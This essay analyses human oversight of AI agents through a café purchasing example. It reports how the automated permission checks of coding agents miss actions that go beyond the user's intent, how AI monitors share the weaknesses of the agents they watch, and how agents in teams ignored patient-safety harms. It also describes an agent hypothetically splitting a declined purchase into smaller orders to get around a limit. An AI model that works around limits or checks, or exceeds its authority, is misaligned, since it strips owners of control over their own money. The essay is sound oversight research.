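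Supervision can also help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. But supervising took more mental effort, and participants were less aware of the manipulation because they split their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen.

### Watching instead of approving

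People can supervise an agent without approving each step. Experienced users of Claude Code rely more on interrupting it, but not every interruption catches an error. In Anthropic's February study, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.

In the same study, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because experienced users, who grant more independence, may take on more of the complex tasks.

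Interrupting an agent works well in programming because the work can take many minutes and version control can often restore what the agent changed. The café owner has far less chance to interrupt a payment, which takes a second. She could interrupt a several-day negotiation over a coffee contract if the platform lets her follow it.

### Green's criticism of oversight rules

The worry that human oversight may be mostly for show predates today's agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms, such as those that advise judges on whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Green argued that people could not provide the oversight these policies required. They struggled to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and training or explanations did not reliably help.

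Green's second criticism was that rules requiring human oversight legitimise flawed systems. A government agency can adopt a questionable algorithm and reassure the public that an official makes the final decision. If the algorithm then causes harm, the official takes the blame, while the agency that bought it and the company that built it escape scrutiny. Green wanted agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence.

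A purchasing platform could use approvals that the café owner gave without reading the requests in the same way. Anthropic's experiment is the kind of evidence Green asked for, although Anthropic is the seller, commissioned the experiment, and published it alongside its own replacement for approval.

The comparison with government is limited because the officials Green wrote about made decisions about other people, who gained nothing from careless oversight. The café owner is deciding about her own money and suppliers, so her agreement matters even if she is poor at spotting mistakes.

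### Fewer and better requests

These findings are often taken to mean that people should receive fewer approval requests, with better information in each. The case for fewer requests is that reviewers have limited attention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that non-technical staff there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the reviewer who receives five hundred will approve a malicious action out of habit. Its results come from modelling, not from tests on people.

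If the owner performed like Anthropic's testers, keeping her fresh would raise the share of bad orders she catches from 5% to 17%, so she would still miss most of them. In another group in Yan's study, an automated filter cut the requests from 18 to 10 while still referring all seven unnecessary actions to the participants. They stopped 53.9% of those actions, no better than people who reviewed all 18 requests. The sessions took about 11 minutes, so fatigue may not have set in.

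There is stronger evidence for better information. In one of the tasks Hossain and colleagues describe, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request alone doesn't reveal the problem. The researchers tested four versions of the request, each with 20 volunteers:

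| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

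Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two versions is small enough that the true effect could be zero. The researchers call their analysis exploratory, but the large gap between the first and last versions suggests that a good request is worth the owner's time.

The last version took about twice as long to read as the first, so she could read half as many requests in the same total time. Whether this would protect her better depends on which requests the platform dropped. She would catch 45% of bad orders with the first version and about 76% with the last, if she were asked about every order. If the platform dropped half the requests at random, she would catch 76% of half the bad orders, or about 38% of the total, which is less than with the first version. If it dropped only requests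 about harmless orders, she would still catch about 76%.

Sending fewer requests therefore helps only when the threshold reliably separates orders that need approval from those that don't. In programming, irreversibility would be a clear threshold. Only 0.8% of agents' actions in Anthropic's February study appeared irreversible, based on a model's classification. Irreversibility would work less well for the café's orders, which also need limits on amounts and suppliers.

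A better request should also make clear what a refusal covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that an agent may find another route after a user denies an action. If the owner refuses 24 kilos of coffee from an unknown roaster, the agent might order 12 kilos from the same roaster, or 24 from another one. The request should let her say whether she is rejecting the quantity, the roaster or any replacement for her usual coffee. The study also warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish work, so a platform shouldn't treat a string of approvals as a reason to stop asking.

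### An automated check in place of a person

Claude Code's check works as follows:

1. Built-in rules let harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without review.
2. For most other actions, a model makes a quick yes-or-no judgment and leans towards blocking.
3. If it objects, it reasons through the action more carefully before deciding.
4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring back manual approval.

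The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision.

The check's miss rate depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, first published in March 2026, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. That is about nine misses, so the rate is uncertain. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to defeat a later version with artificial attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check.

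Independent researchers chose harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were not. The check missed 81% of out-of-scope actions, partly because it never reviewed edits to files inside the project. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later used the same tasks to test the checks in three products. Claude Code's check missed 54% of out-of-scope actions, Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 80% and OpenAI's Codex missed 93%. None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

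| Test of Claude Code's check | Type of action | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August experiment | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research, after improvements | Artificial attacks | 7% |
| Anthropic, March evaluation | Real actions beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues | Actions beyond limits the user left vague | 81% |
| Yang and colleagues, newer version | The same kind of action | 54% |

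The evidence suggests that the automated check is better than a tired or inattentive person at stopping clearly dangerous commands. It does much worse when an action is dangerous because it goes beyond what the user meant. It also blocked 0.4% of employees' ordinary actions in Anthropic's March evaluation and 37% of permitted actions in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

Anthropic accepts that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's own site, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who follows Anthropic's advice on production systems. The engineer uses the check for most work but personally reviews each action when an agent is changing live infrastructure.

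In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would make the check the default in most Claude apps, so the check's limits now matter beyond programming. The published safety data come from Claude Code, so a café owner who used one of these apps to buy supplies would be relying on evidence about software commands.

### What the check cannot supply

The check estimates whether an action is dangerous. Approval also settles whether the principal agreed to it, which can't be judged from how much damage the action could do. A €40 order for a different brand of oat drink may be low risk, but the owner may have promised her regulars the old one. She may also have decided last week to put a €4,000 deposit on an espresso machine, even though that is risky.

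In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the check would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The café's agent could make the same mistake with "sort out the milk situation" and cancel the dairy contract.

A check can also approve an action that the user hasn't authorised if it rates the risk as low enough. The Codex check rates both an action's risk and how clearly the user authorised it. After Yang and colleagues stated the user's limits explicitly, the check gave 76 forbidden actions a low rating for authorisation. It blocked all 46 that it rated as high risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated as medium risk, usually citing their small scale or reversibility. In the café, a check like this might approve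 an order that the owner had ruled out, because the order was small and she could return the goods.

The best remedy in these tests was to tell the system what the user allowed. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files without telling it to delete only her own. When Yang and colleagues added such rules to the requests, the three checks' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checks also blocked fewer permitted actions. A stronger model did not reliably help. When the agents repeated the tasks and were given the rules, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

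These rules were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the test's answer key. A café owner would have to write her own, and Yan found that people are reluctant to commit in advance. Participants in one group each set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and 114 of their 140 rules were "ask". They then approved 67% of the unnecessary actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules. The groups did not see exactly the same requests, so the rules may not have caused the difference. But under a standing mandate made up mostly of "ask" rules, the owner's protection still depends on how well she reads each request.

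An automated check can thus enforce a mandate, but the mandate has to come from the owner. Some people want to make a decision themselves even when the risk is small. Evan Magnussen, the platform engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, configured the check not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. "I personally don't like Claude to just act on my behalf" in such cases, Magnussen told Vorwerck. He wants to decide what goes out in his name, even though a model may be able to judge that a message is harmless.

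A purchasing platform has a further reason to keep the check's decision separate from the owner's approval, because it would run both the agent and the check. If the check's decision counted as her approval, the platform would be consenting to its own orders on her behalf. Its records should therefore show whether she approved the order, the order fell within a mandate she had given, or the check only found nothing dangerous in it, which is not evidence that she agreed.

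## The oversight a principal must keep

Suppose the café owner reads a two-year coffee contract and approves it. In the seventh month, the roaster starts delivering 900-gram bags at the price of a kilo. The agent checks invoices by counting bags, so it keeps paying. Her approval was sound, but it doesn't protect her from this. Oversight is everything she does to watch, correct and stop the agent. Besides approval, it consists of knowing what the agent is doing, understanding why, being able to intervene and to stop it, and keeping records.

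How much of this oversight a business owner may give up depends on who would be harmed. If the agent can only waste her money, she should be free to supervise it loosely, as she could a human employee. But she can't accept a risk on behalf of a customer with a nut allergy. It also matters whether she has stopped using a power or lost it. If she ignores the list of orders for a month, she can still open it when something looks wrong, unless her contract lets the platform hide it. A rule could let her ignore the list but forbid her from agreeing to let the platform hide it.

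### Knowing and understanding

The platform can do most of the reporting to the owner, for example through a live list of orders and alerts about unusual ones. IMDA suggests sending alerts for events such as repeated failed attempts to use a tool, and using statistical methods to detect abnormal sequences of actions. In the café, three declined payments in an hour would justify an alert. A second AI system could do the constant monitoring that a person would find tedious. But whoever runs the alerts decides what counts as unusual, and a platform that earns commission from one wholesaler has little reason to flag that wholesaler's growing share of the orders. The owner, or a tool she has chosen herself, must therefore keep access to the full list.

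It is harder to give the owner enough understanding to judge a decision. To judge a change of dairy, she needs both prices, the stock reading and the agent's assumptions about next week's sales, but she doesn't need to know how a language model works. Similarly, before Tencent's CodeBuddy asks a programmer to approve a complicated command, it explains in plain language what the command will do, such as copy a database without changing it. The owner can check this kind of explanation against the facts, for example by looking at an invoice if the agent reports that the old dairy raised its prices.

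An account of the agent's reasoning is harder to check than the facts behind an order, and the platform may not be able to provide a reliable one. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of the EU AI Act, points out that companies building on another firm's model will probably lack the information needed to help users interpret its output. A law requiring a full explanation of every decision might therefore demand something that nobody involved has. But the platform can always supply the facts behind an order, and the owner should be able to insist on them.

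### Intervening and stopping

Intervening means changing one action and letting the rest continue, for example by correcting a quantity or taking over a negotiation. A platform can allow time to intervene before payments go out by collecting the day's orders and sending them all at four o'clock, though urgent orders would need a way around the delay. The owner can reasonably let the platform or an automated check hold a suspicious order, because a mistaken hold usually only delays a delivery. But she shouldn't have to let either replace the expensive beans she chose with cheaper ones.

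Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the usual emergency tools will work on agents. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so someone has to foresee those events, but agents often meet situations that nobody foresaw. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, which may not exist after an irreversible action. The first objection applies more to automatic switches than to a button the owner presses herself. If 3,000 unexpected gloves arrive, she can press the button, but she will already have paid for them.

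A badly designed stop can also do damage. If it interrupts the weekly order halfway, the café may have cups but no milk. A good stop would block new orders, cancel the agent's card and passwords, finish or withdraw whatever is in progress, and give the owner a list of running contracts and their deadlines. The owner needs the list because the coffee contract will renew automatically in October even if the agent is off.

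The stop also has to work on an agent that is looking for another way to finish its task. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published on 14 September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If the café's card declined an €1,800 order for cups, an agent that followed the code would report that it couldn't buy them instead of placing four orders of €450.

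*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code runs to 37 pages and is supposed to guide model development from 2027. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not yet used it in training and was still asking for feedback. Even a final version would be one company's statement about its own models, and a café owner could hardly test whether they follow it. She is safer if she can stop the model partly through something it doesn't control, such as a bank, which can cancel a card regardless of what the model does.

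The principal has no good reason to give up her power to stop the agent. Keeping it takes almost no effort, and she may need it when all other oversight has failed. The platform should also be able to stop agents, in case a fraud hits hundreds of cafés at once, and a monitoring system could be allowed to use that power. But neither the platform nor the monitoring system should be able to disable the principal's stop, especially if the platform earns a fee on each order.

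### Keeping records

Terminal 3, whose payroll agent never sees a salary, logs every step of the agent's work in a ledger designed to expose tampering. According to IMDA, the ledger includes the actions that the hardware blocked. Those entries can show that an agent repeatedly tried to exceed its limit, which a list of completed orders would not.

The platform is the obvious record-keeper for the café because it sees every step, but it is also the party the owner is most likely to have a dispute with later. She should therefore be able to download a copy of the records at any time, and the platform should not be able to rewrite old entries. Another AI can summarise the records for her as long as the originals are kept. She should not be able to waive record-keeping altogether, because other people depend on it. For example, a customer who falls ill after drinking a substituted oat drink needs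 to find out who ordered it and why.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's *Article 14* divides oversight in much the same way. It applies to high-risk AI systems, and its main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system or has one developed and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The measures have to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and its setting. The provider either builds them in or specifies them for the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system in a professional capacity. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

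- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest standard, given how many dangerous commands professional testers approved in Anthropic's experiment.

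Gardhouse and colleagues find the deployer's duties surprisingly light. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to competent people with suitable training and authority, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend it if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. In their reading, nothing clearly obliges the deployer to implement the provider's oversight measures. Article 26 could be read more strictly, because deployers must follow the instructions for use, and a provider could use these to require that a person confirm each rejection of a job applicant. But the provider would then decide how strict the duty is, and may not want to put customers off with demanding instructions.

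A café's purchasing agent would almost certainly fall outside Article 14. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring, education or credit scoring. The Stockholm agent ordered napkins and also advertised for staff. If a café's agent also ranked the applicants, that part of its work would probably count as high-risk, and the owner would have a deployer's duties for it.

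None of these duties applies yet. In the summer of 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A platform that replaces its agent's model every few months will have to work out whether each replacement is a significant change.

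Article 14 sets one fixed approval threshold, for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the settings where a false match does most harm. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

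The benefit of a second checker depends on how well each person checks. If each catches 60% of false matches, roughly the share of overreaching actions that people stopped in Yan's experiment, both will miss only 16%. If each catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, both will miss about 75%. These figures assume the two work independently. A colleague who has already seen the operator's answer will probably add less.

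### Whom Article 22 of the GDPR protects

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also brings a human into automated decisions, but to protect the person the decision affects. It gives her the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with her, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. If the exception is for a contract or consent, she can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

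If the café's agent rejects barista applicants by itself, the café must respect the applicants' right under Article 22, and the owner can't waive it for them. If she clicks "reject all" on a list she hasn't read, the decision is arguably just as automated. Article 22 doesn't protect the owner when the agent buys 6,000 napkins, because the agent is making a decision on her behalf, not about her. It might protect her if a wholesaler's software refused her credit as a sole trader.

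### Checking the overseer

A café could have a stop button, a list of orders and a named person in charge of both, but nobody paying attention. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on Article 14, discusses tests that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The café would need an experiment to find out whether anyone presses the button in time, because a checklist would only confirm that the button exists.

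In version 1.5 of its framework, published in May 2026, Singapore's IMDA added practices against automation bias. Organisations can track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond, since very quick responses may mean they have stopped reading. Organisations can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. IMDA also recommends training reviewers to recognise common failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy, and making sure they know the subject well enough to judge the agent's work. For high-risk actions, organisations can require reviewers to give a written reason before they approve or reject.

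These measures can mislead. An owner who knows her dairy order by heart can approve it properly in two seconds. Once a company sets targets, its staff can meet them by waiting ten seconds before they click, or by refusing a harmless order now and then. A test with planted mistakes is harder to game. The platform could occasionally show a reviewer an absurd order that it won't actually send, then tell her whether she caught it. This would soon produce useful figures for a department of 50 reviewers, but for one café owner who sees four planted orders a year, it would mostly serve as a reminder to check carefully.

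On 1 July 2026, after a two-week consultation in the spring, China's national committee for information security standards published security guidelines for deploying and using agents. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026) classes them as cybersecurity regulation for organisations that deploy or use agents built on large models. Unlike Article 14, which starts with the provider, the guidelines are directed at businesses that use agents, including the café in the running example.

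### Kolt's doubts about incentives and monitoring

Kolt argues that the traditional ways of controlling a delegate may fail with AI agents because lawyers and economists developed them for people. Software has no self-interest, so a bonus would not motivate it. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who objects that a program that cared about its own resources would have the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Incentives are also meant to correct bad motives, such as those of a disloyal chief executive. They may not help with an AI agent that gives a customer false information, because it usually lacks competence.

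AI agents are hard to monitor for reasons besides their speed. People often hire an agent because they lack the skill to do a job, so they also lack the skill to check the work. Some business decisions are also hard to evaluate at the time the agent makes them. Kolt cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who see a tautology in relying on humans to monitor systems designed to improve on human performance.

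The argument about incentives seems right for the model, but the company running it responds to money. If the platform earned a share of the café's verified savings instead of a fee per order, it would have less reason to split deliveries. Kolt, who also wants liability rules for AI agents, would probably accept this.

Kolt's doubts about monitoring are weaker for the café than for a large company, because judging a result is often easier than producing it. The owner couldn't compare forty wholesalers in a morning, but she can see that 3,000 gloves are too many. The agent's speed also matters less when it places a few dozen orders a week and the goods take a day to arrive. The doubts are stronger when the agent negotiates a coffee price tied to a commodity index, or when a firm's agents take thousands of actions an hour.

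For cases like these, Kolt considers using AI agents to monitor other agents and calls the idea promising but potentially perilous. The monitors have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch, and people who trust them may be less prepared when they fail. A monitor can prevent problems if it can block an action before it happens, as Claude Code's automated check does, although Kolt says that monitoring only identifies them. The worry about shared weaknesses has better support, since that check missed more than half of the out-of-scope actions when users left their limits vague.

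A shop experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues recount supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month, and Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Months later, the business did much better with improved models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent acting as chief executive. Then the same system moved to the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Anthropic had changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much the second agent contributed to the earlier improvement, but it didn't prevent the losses at the newspaper.

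### Who oversees a sub-agent

The platform's purchasing agent might pass the renewal of the coffee contract to a negotiating agent and the invoices to a payment agent. Kolt explains that under the common law an agent generally may not appoint a subagent unless it reasonably believes, from something the principal has communicated, that she consents. It may also appoint one in an emergency, when it can't reach her and has to protect her interests. The café's owner could agree in her mandate to certain kinds of subagent, and if the freezer supplier's website failed while she was on a plane, the agent could bring in another agent to find ice.

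Kolt leaves open whether a sub-agent should report only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human principal. The owner has good reason to want it to report to both, because the appointing agent may be the source of an error. Her stop button also has to stop every sub-agent, or the negotiator could go on making offers after the purchasing agent has shut down.

Safin and Balta distinguish fixed checkpoints from escalation, which happens only when the agent decides it needs help. The difference matters more in a chain of agents, because a negotiating agent that is unsure about an exclusivity clause may escalate only to the purchasing agent. A checkpoint before any long contract avoids this if the request goes straight to the owner.

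Even a well-organised team of agents can overlook a problem that a single agent would have dealt with. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents worked from 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, and even if the other 73 were discharged, the average would be $1,445.

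The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared the choice made by a single agent with that made by a team, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two weakest. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest on another task. Testing a single agent is therefore not enough to predict how a team of them will behave.

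Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, known from studies of bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe. When they came across harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Each of them was sticking to its assignment, which is usually what a developer wants. The researchers then tried to close the gap:

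| Change to the team | Result in the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| A group chat | Some improvement with two models |
| Review of each agent's work, with or without safety instructions | No reliable improvement |
| Telling every programmer it is responsible for safety | No reliable improvement |
| Requiring programmers to refer safety concerns to the manager | No reliable improvement |
| A written safety specification from the manager | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
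| One programmer named as safety lead, with power to change any file | Effective with three of the five models |
| The specification and the safety lead together | Reliable with all the models |

This also bears on Kolt's argument. Bonuses may have no effect on software, but putting one member in charge and giving it the power to act, a remedy human organisations have long used, worked on these teams.

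In the café, the payment agent confirms that the number of coffee bags matches the invoice, and the stock agent detects that the coffee runs out sooner than it used to. Neither is assigned to connect these facts. A lead agent with the power to hold payments might connect them and tell the owner about the 900-gram bags. But the teams in the experiment had no human member, so the results cannot show that a lead agent could replace the owner. All five models also came from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, and the task posed a direct conflict between lives and money. The café's conflicts are milder, and its agents may behave differently.

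### What a consumer can be asked to do

Most of these rules are written for principals with staff. IMDA and the Chinese guidelines address organisations, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A consumer whose agent orders groceries therefore has no duty of oversight under the Act. That seems right, because a company can train a reviewer, give her time for the work and replace her if she does it badly, while a consumer would have to review the decisions of an agent she uses to save time.

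It is fair to ask her for things that an ordinary person can do in a few minutes and that make a real difference. A lawmaker could divide the work roughly like this:

| Part of oversight | A company | A consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Sets them for each agent and reviews them regularly | Chooses a budget, and a low one applies if she chooses none |
| Knowing | A named, trained person monitors the agents | Keeps her contact details current and reads alerts about large or unusual purchases |
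| Understanding | Finds out what data and assumptions the agents use | Gets a short explanation and needn't investigate further |
| Stopping | Tests a procedure that covers every sub-agent | Has one button, and uses it if she sees that something is wrong |
| Records | Keeps its own copy | Can download the platform's copy |
| Checking the overseer | Tracks override rates and response times, and plants mistakes | Nothing |

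The platform must handle whatever oversight the consumer doesn't, and make her share easy. If it sends her thirty alerts a week, it would be unfair to blame her for missing one.

The café owner fits neither category well. In law she is a business, but she has no compliance department, and a duty to analyse her response times would be absurd. She already checks deliveries, watches her costs and keeps invoices for the tax office. A law could build on those habits by expecting her to compare what arrives with what the agent ordered and to look at the month's total. Weighing one bag of coffee would have exposed the roaster. But she could hardly be expected to know that the platform had split the work among three agents, none of which was checking the weight.

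## When an agent acts without authority: who is bound and who pays

Suppose the café's agent needs the owner's approval for any order above €1,000. It usually buys 40 kilos of coffee at a time for €720. One day it orders 400 kilos for €7,200, and a fault in the platform's software lets the order through without sending it to the owner for approval. The roaster delivers the coffee. The café uses two kilos a day, so it now has more than six months' supply, and most of it will go stale.

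The agent has broken the approval rule, but whether the roaster gets paid depends on whether an order that no human reviewed can form a valid contract, and on whether that contract binds the café. Who finally bears the loss is a separate question. If the owner has to pay, she might use 100 kilos in time, sell another 100 to other cafés at half price and throw the rest away, losing €4,500. She could owe the roaster the full €7,200 and still have a claim for €4,500 against the platform.

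A legislator who sets an approval threshold therefore also has to decide what happens when an agent exceeds it without approval. If the contract is void, the roaster bears the loss, although he did nothing wrong. If the contract stands and the platform must compensate the owner, the platform pays for its own fault. If the law doesn't address the question, the loss will probably stay with the owner, whom the threshold was supposed to protect.

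### Apparent authority and ratification

Under long-standing common law rules, a human purchasing manager who exceeds his limit may still bind the owner. His actual authority ended at €1,000, but he may also have apparent authority. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, this exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and the belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. If the owner let her manager order coffee for years and never told the roaster about the limit, the roaster could hold her to an order for €1,200. An order for €7,200 would be harder to enforce, because it is ten times the usual size and the roaster would have good reason to check with her first.

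Ratification is approval after the event. If the owner decides to keep the coffee her manager bought, the contract binds her as if she had authorised it from the start. This applies only if she knows the important facts and accepts the whole deal, so she can't keep 40 kilos at the bulk price and send back the rest unless the roaster agrees.

Businesses already face similar choices with software. Desai and Riedl mention a company head who honoured the wrong prices that the company's AI tools had quoted to customers. Air Canada resisted honouring a fare that its customer service software had promised, and was held liable.

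Apparent authority and ratification fit software awkwardly because they concern the acts of another person. If a program is only an instrument, as it is under the *Restatement*, an order the agent sends is the owner's own act, like a letter from her typewriter. The roaster then doesn't need apparent authority, and the owner could be worse off than with a human manager, because the roaster doesn't have to show that it reasonably believed the agent had authority. She also has no one else's act to ratify.

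Treating the agent as if it were a person creates other problems. The roaster's belief that the agent had authority must come from the owner's conduct, but he may see only an ordering page that the platform designed for thousands of cafés. He may also use software to run his side of the deal, and software has no beliefs. Ratification raises an even stranger problem, because the agent might confirm the delivery and pay the invoice before the owner knew about either. If those steps counted as her acceptance, the agent would be ratifying its own unauthorised order.

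Desai and Riedl use agency law to identify harms that software should avoid, but they don't think courts should apply it directly to software. They look for technical ways to prevent these harms, which include outsiders' ignorance of an agent's limits. In the café's case, the roaster's ordering system could check the agent's limit before accepting an order. They also want agents to explain their actions well enough for users to see when and how to reverse them, which would give the café's owner the facts she needs to accept or reject the coffee. These measures are sensible, but the law still needs a rule for cases where the check fails.

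### The UNCITRAL Model Law

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model rules for international trade, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. A model law is a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide to each article. The law covers any computer system that can act without needing a person to review or intervene, whether or not its behaviour is predictable.

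Under Article 5, nobody may deny that a contract is valid on the sole ground that no human reviewed the actions that formed it, so the missing approval doesn't by itself undo the coffee order. Other grounds remain available, and UNCITRAL gives the example of a contract that requires human involvement. If the café and the roaster had agreed that a person must confirm any order above 100 kilos, the café could rely on that agreement. A national law could also require approval, because Article 2 preserves other rules that restrict automated systems. But the €1,000 limit exists only in the owner's settings on the platform, and the roaster never agreed to it.

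Article 7 connects the order to a person, so that nobody can answer "the software did it". If the parties have agreed a procedure for this, perhaps by accepting the rules of the same platform, the procedure applies. Otherwise the action belongs to whoever uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL suggests several factors for identifying that person:

- who deployed the system;
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action;
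- who benefited from the action;
- the nature and purpose of the contract;
- trade usage and the parties' established practices.

Most of the factors favor attributing the order to the café. The owner deployed the agent to supply it, the coffee is for her customers, and the roaster has always sent his invoices to her. On the other side, the platform controls many of the agent's parameters and earns a fee on the order. It makes no difference that the owner didn't know about the order, and Article 7 also rules out denying attribution solely because the result was unexpected.

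Attribution does not settle liability. UNCITRAL deliberately left the relationship between a system's user and its provider out of its text, and any claim the owner has against the platform survives. That limit is reasonable for a text on trade law, but a country could enact every article of it and still have no new rule about who bears the €4,500.

### When the seller should have known

Under Article 8 of the Model Law, the roaster can't rely on the order if the café could not reasonably have expected it and the roaster knew, or should have known, that the café didn't expect it. The article is optional because one view during the drafting was that existing contract law could deal with unexpected outputs and that a special rule might interfere with it.

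A roaster who has sold the café 40 kilos at a time for years probably should have known that the agent had no authority to place this order. One who has never sold to the café has nothing to compare the order with, so the café would have to pay him. This seems fair, since the roaster loses the sale only if he had good reason to phone the café and check.

The test is harder to apply if the roaster's software accepted the order at two in the morning. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to determine the state of mind of someone who acts through an automated system. One suggestion was to infer it from the system's design and the circumstances in which the person put it into operation, but UNCITRAL left the matter to judges. A judge could reasonably hold that a roaster who could easily have programmed a warning for tenfold orders ought to have known about the mistake. Otherwise sellers could avoid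 knowing about obvious mistakes by automating their sales.

Article 6 of the European Law Institute's Model Rules lets suppliers choose between confirmation and objection. Article 22 protects consumers by limiting the attribution of a digital assistant's actions to them when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. The more such a test depends on the consumer's expectations rather than on what the seller could have known, the more often an innocent seller will lose.

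The objection is that this is unfair to traders. Suppose a consumer asks her assistant for a small birthday cake and it orders one for 60 people. The baker sees only the order, and by the time she complains, he has baked a cake that nobody else wants. He had no say in how the assistant worked, whereas she chose it and enjoyed its convenience. She might also have changed her mind, and the evidence of that would be in her assistant's records rather than his.

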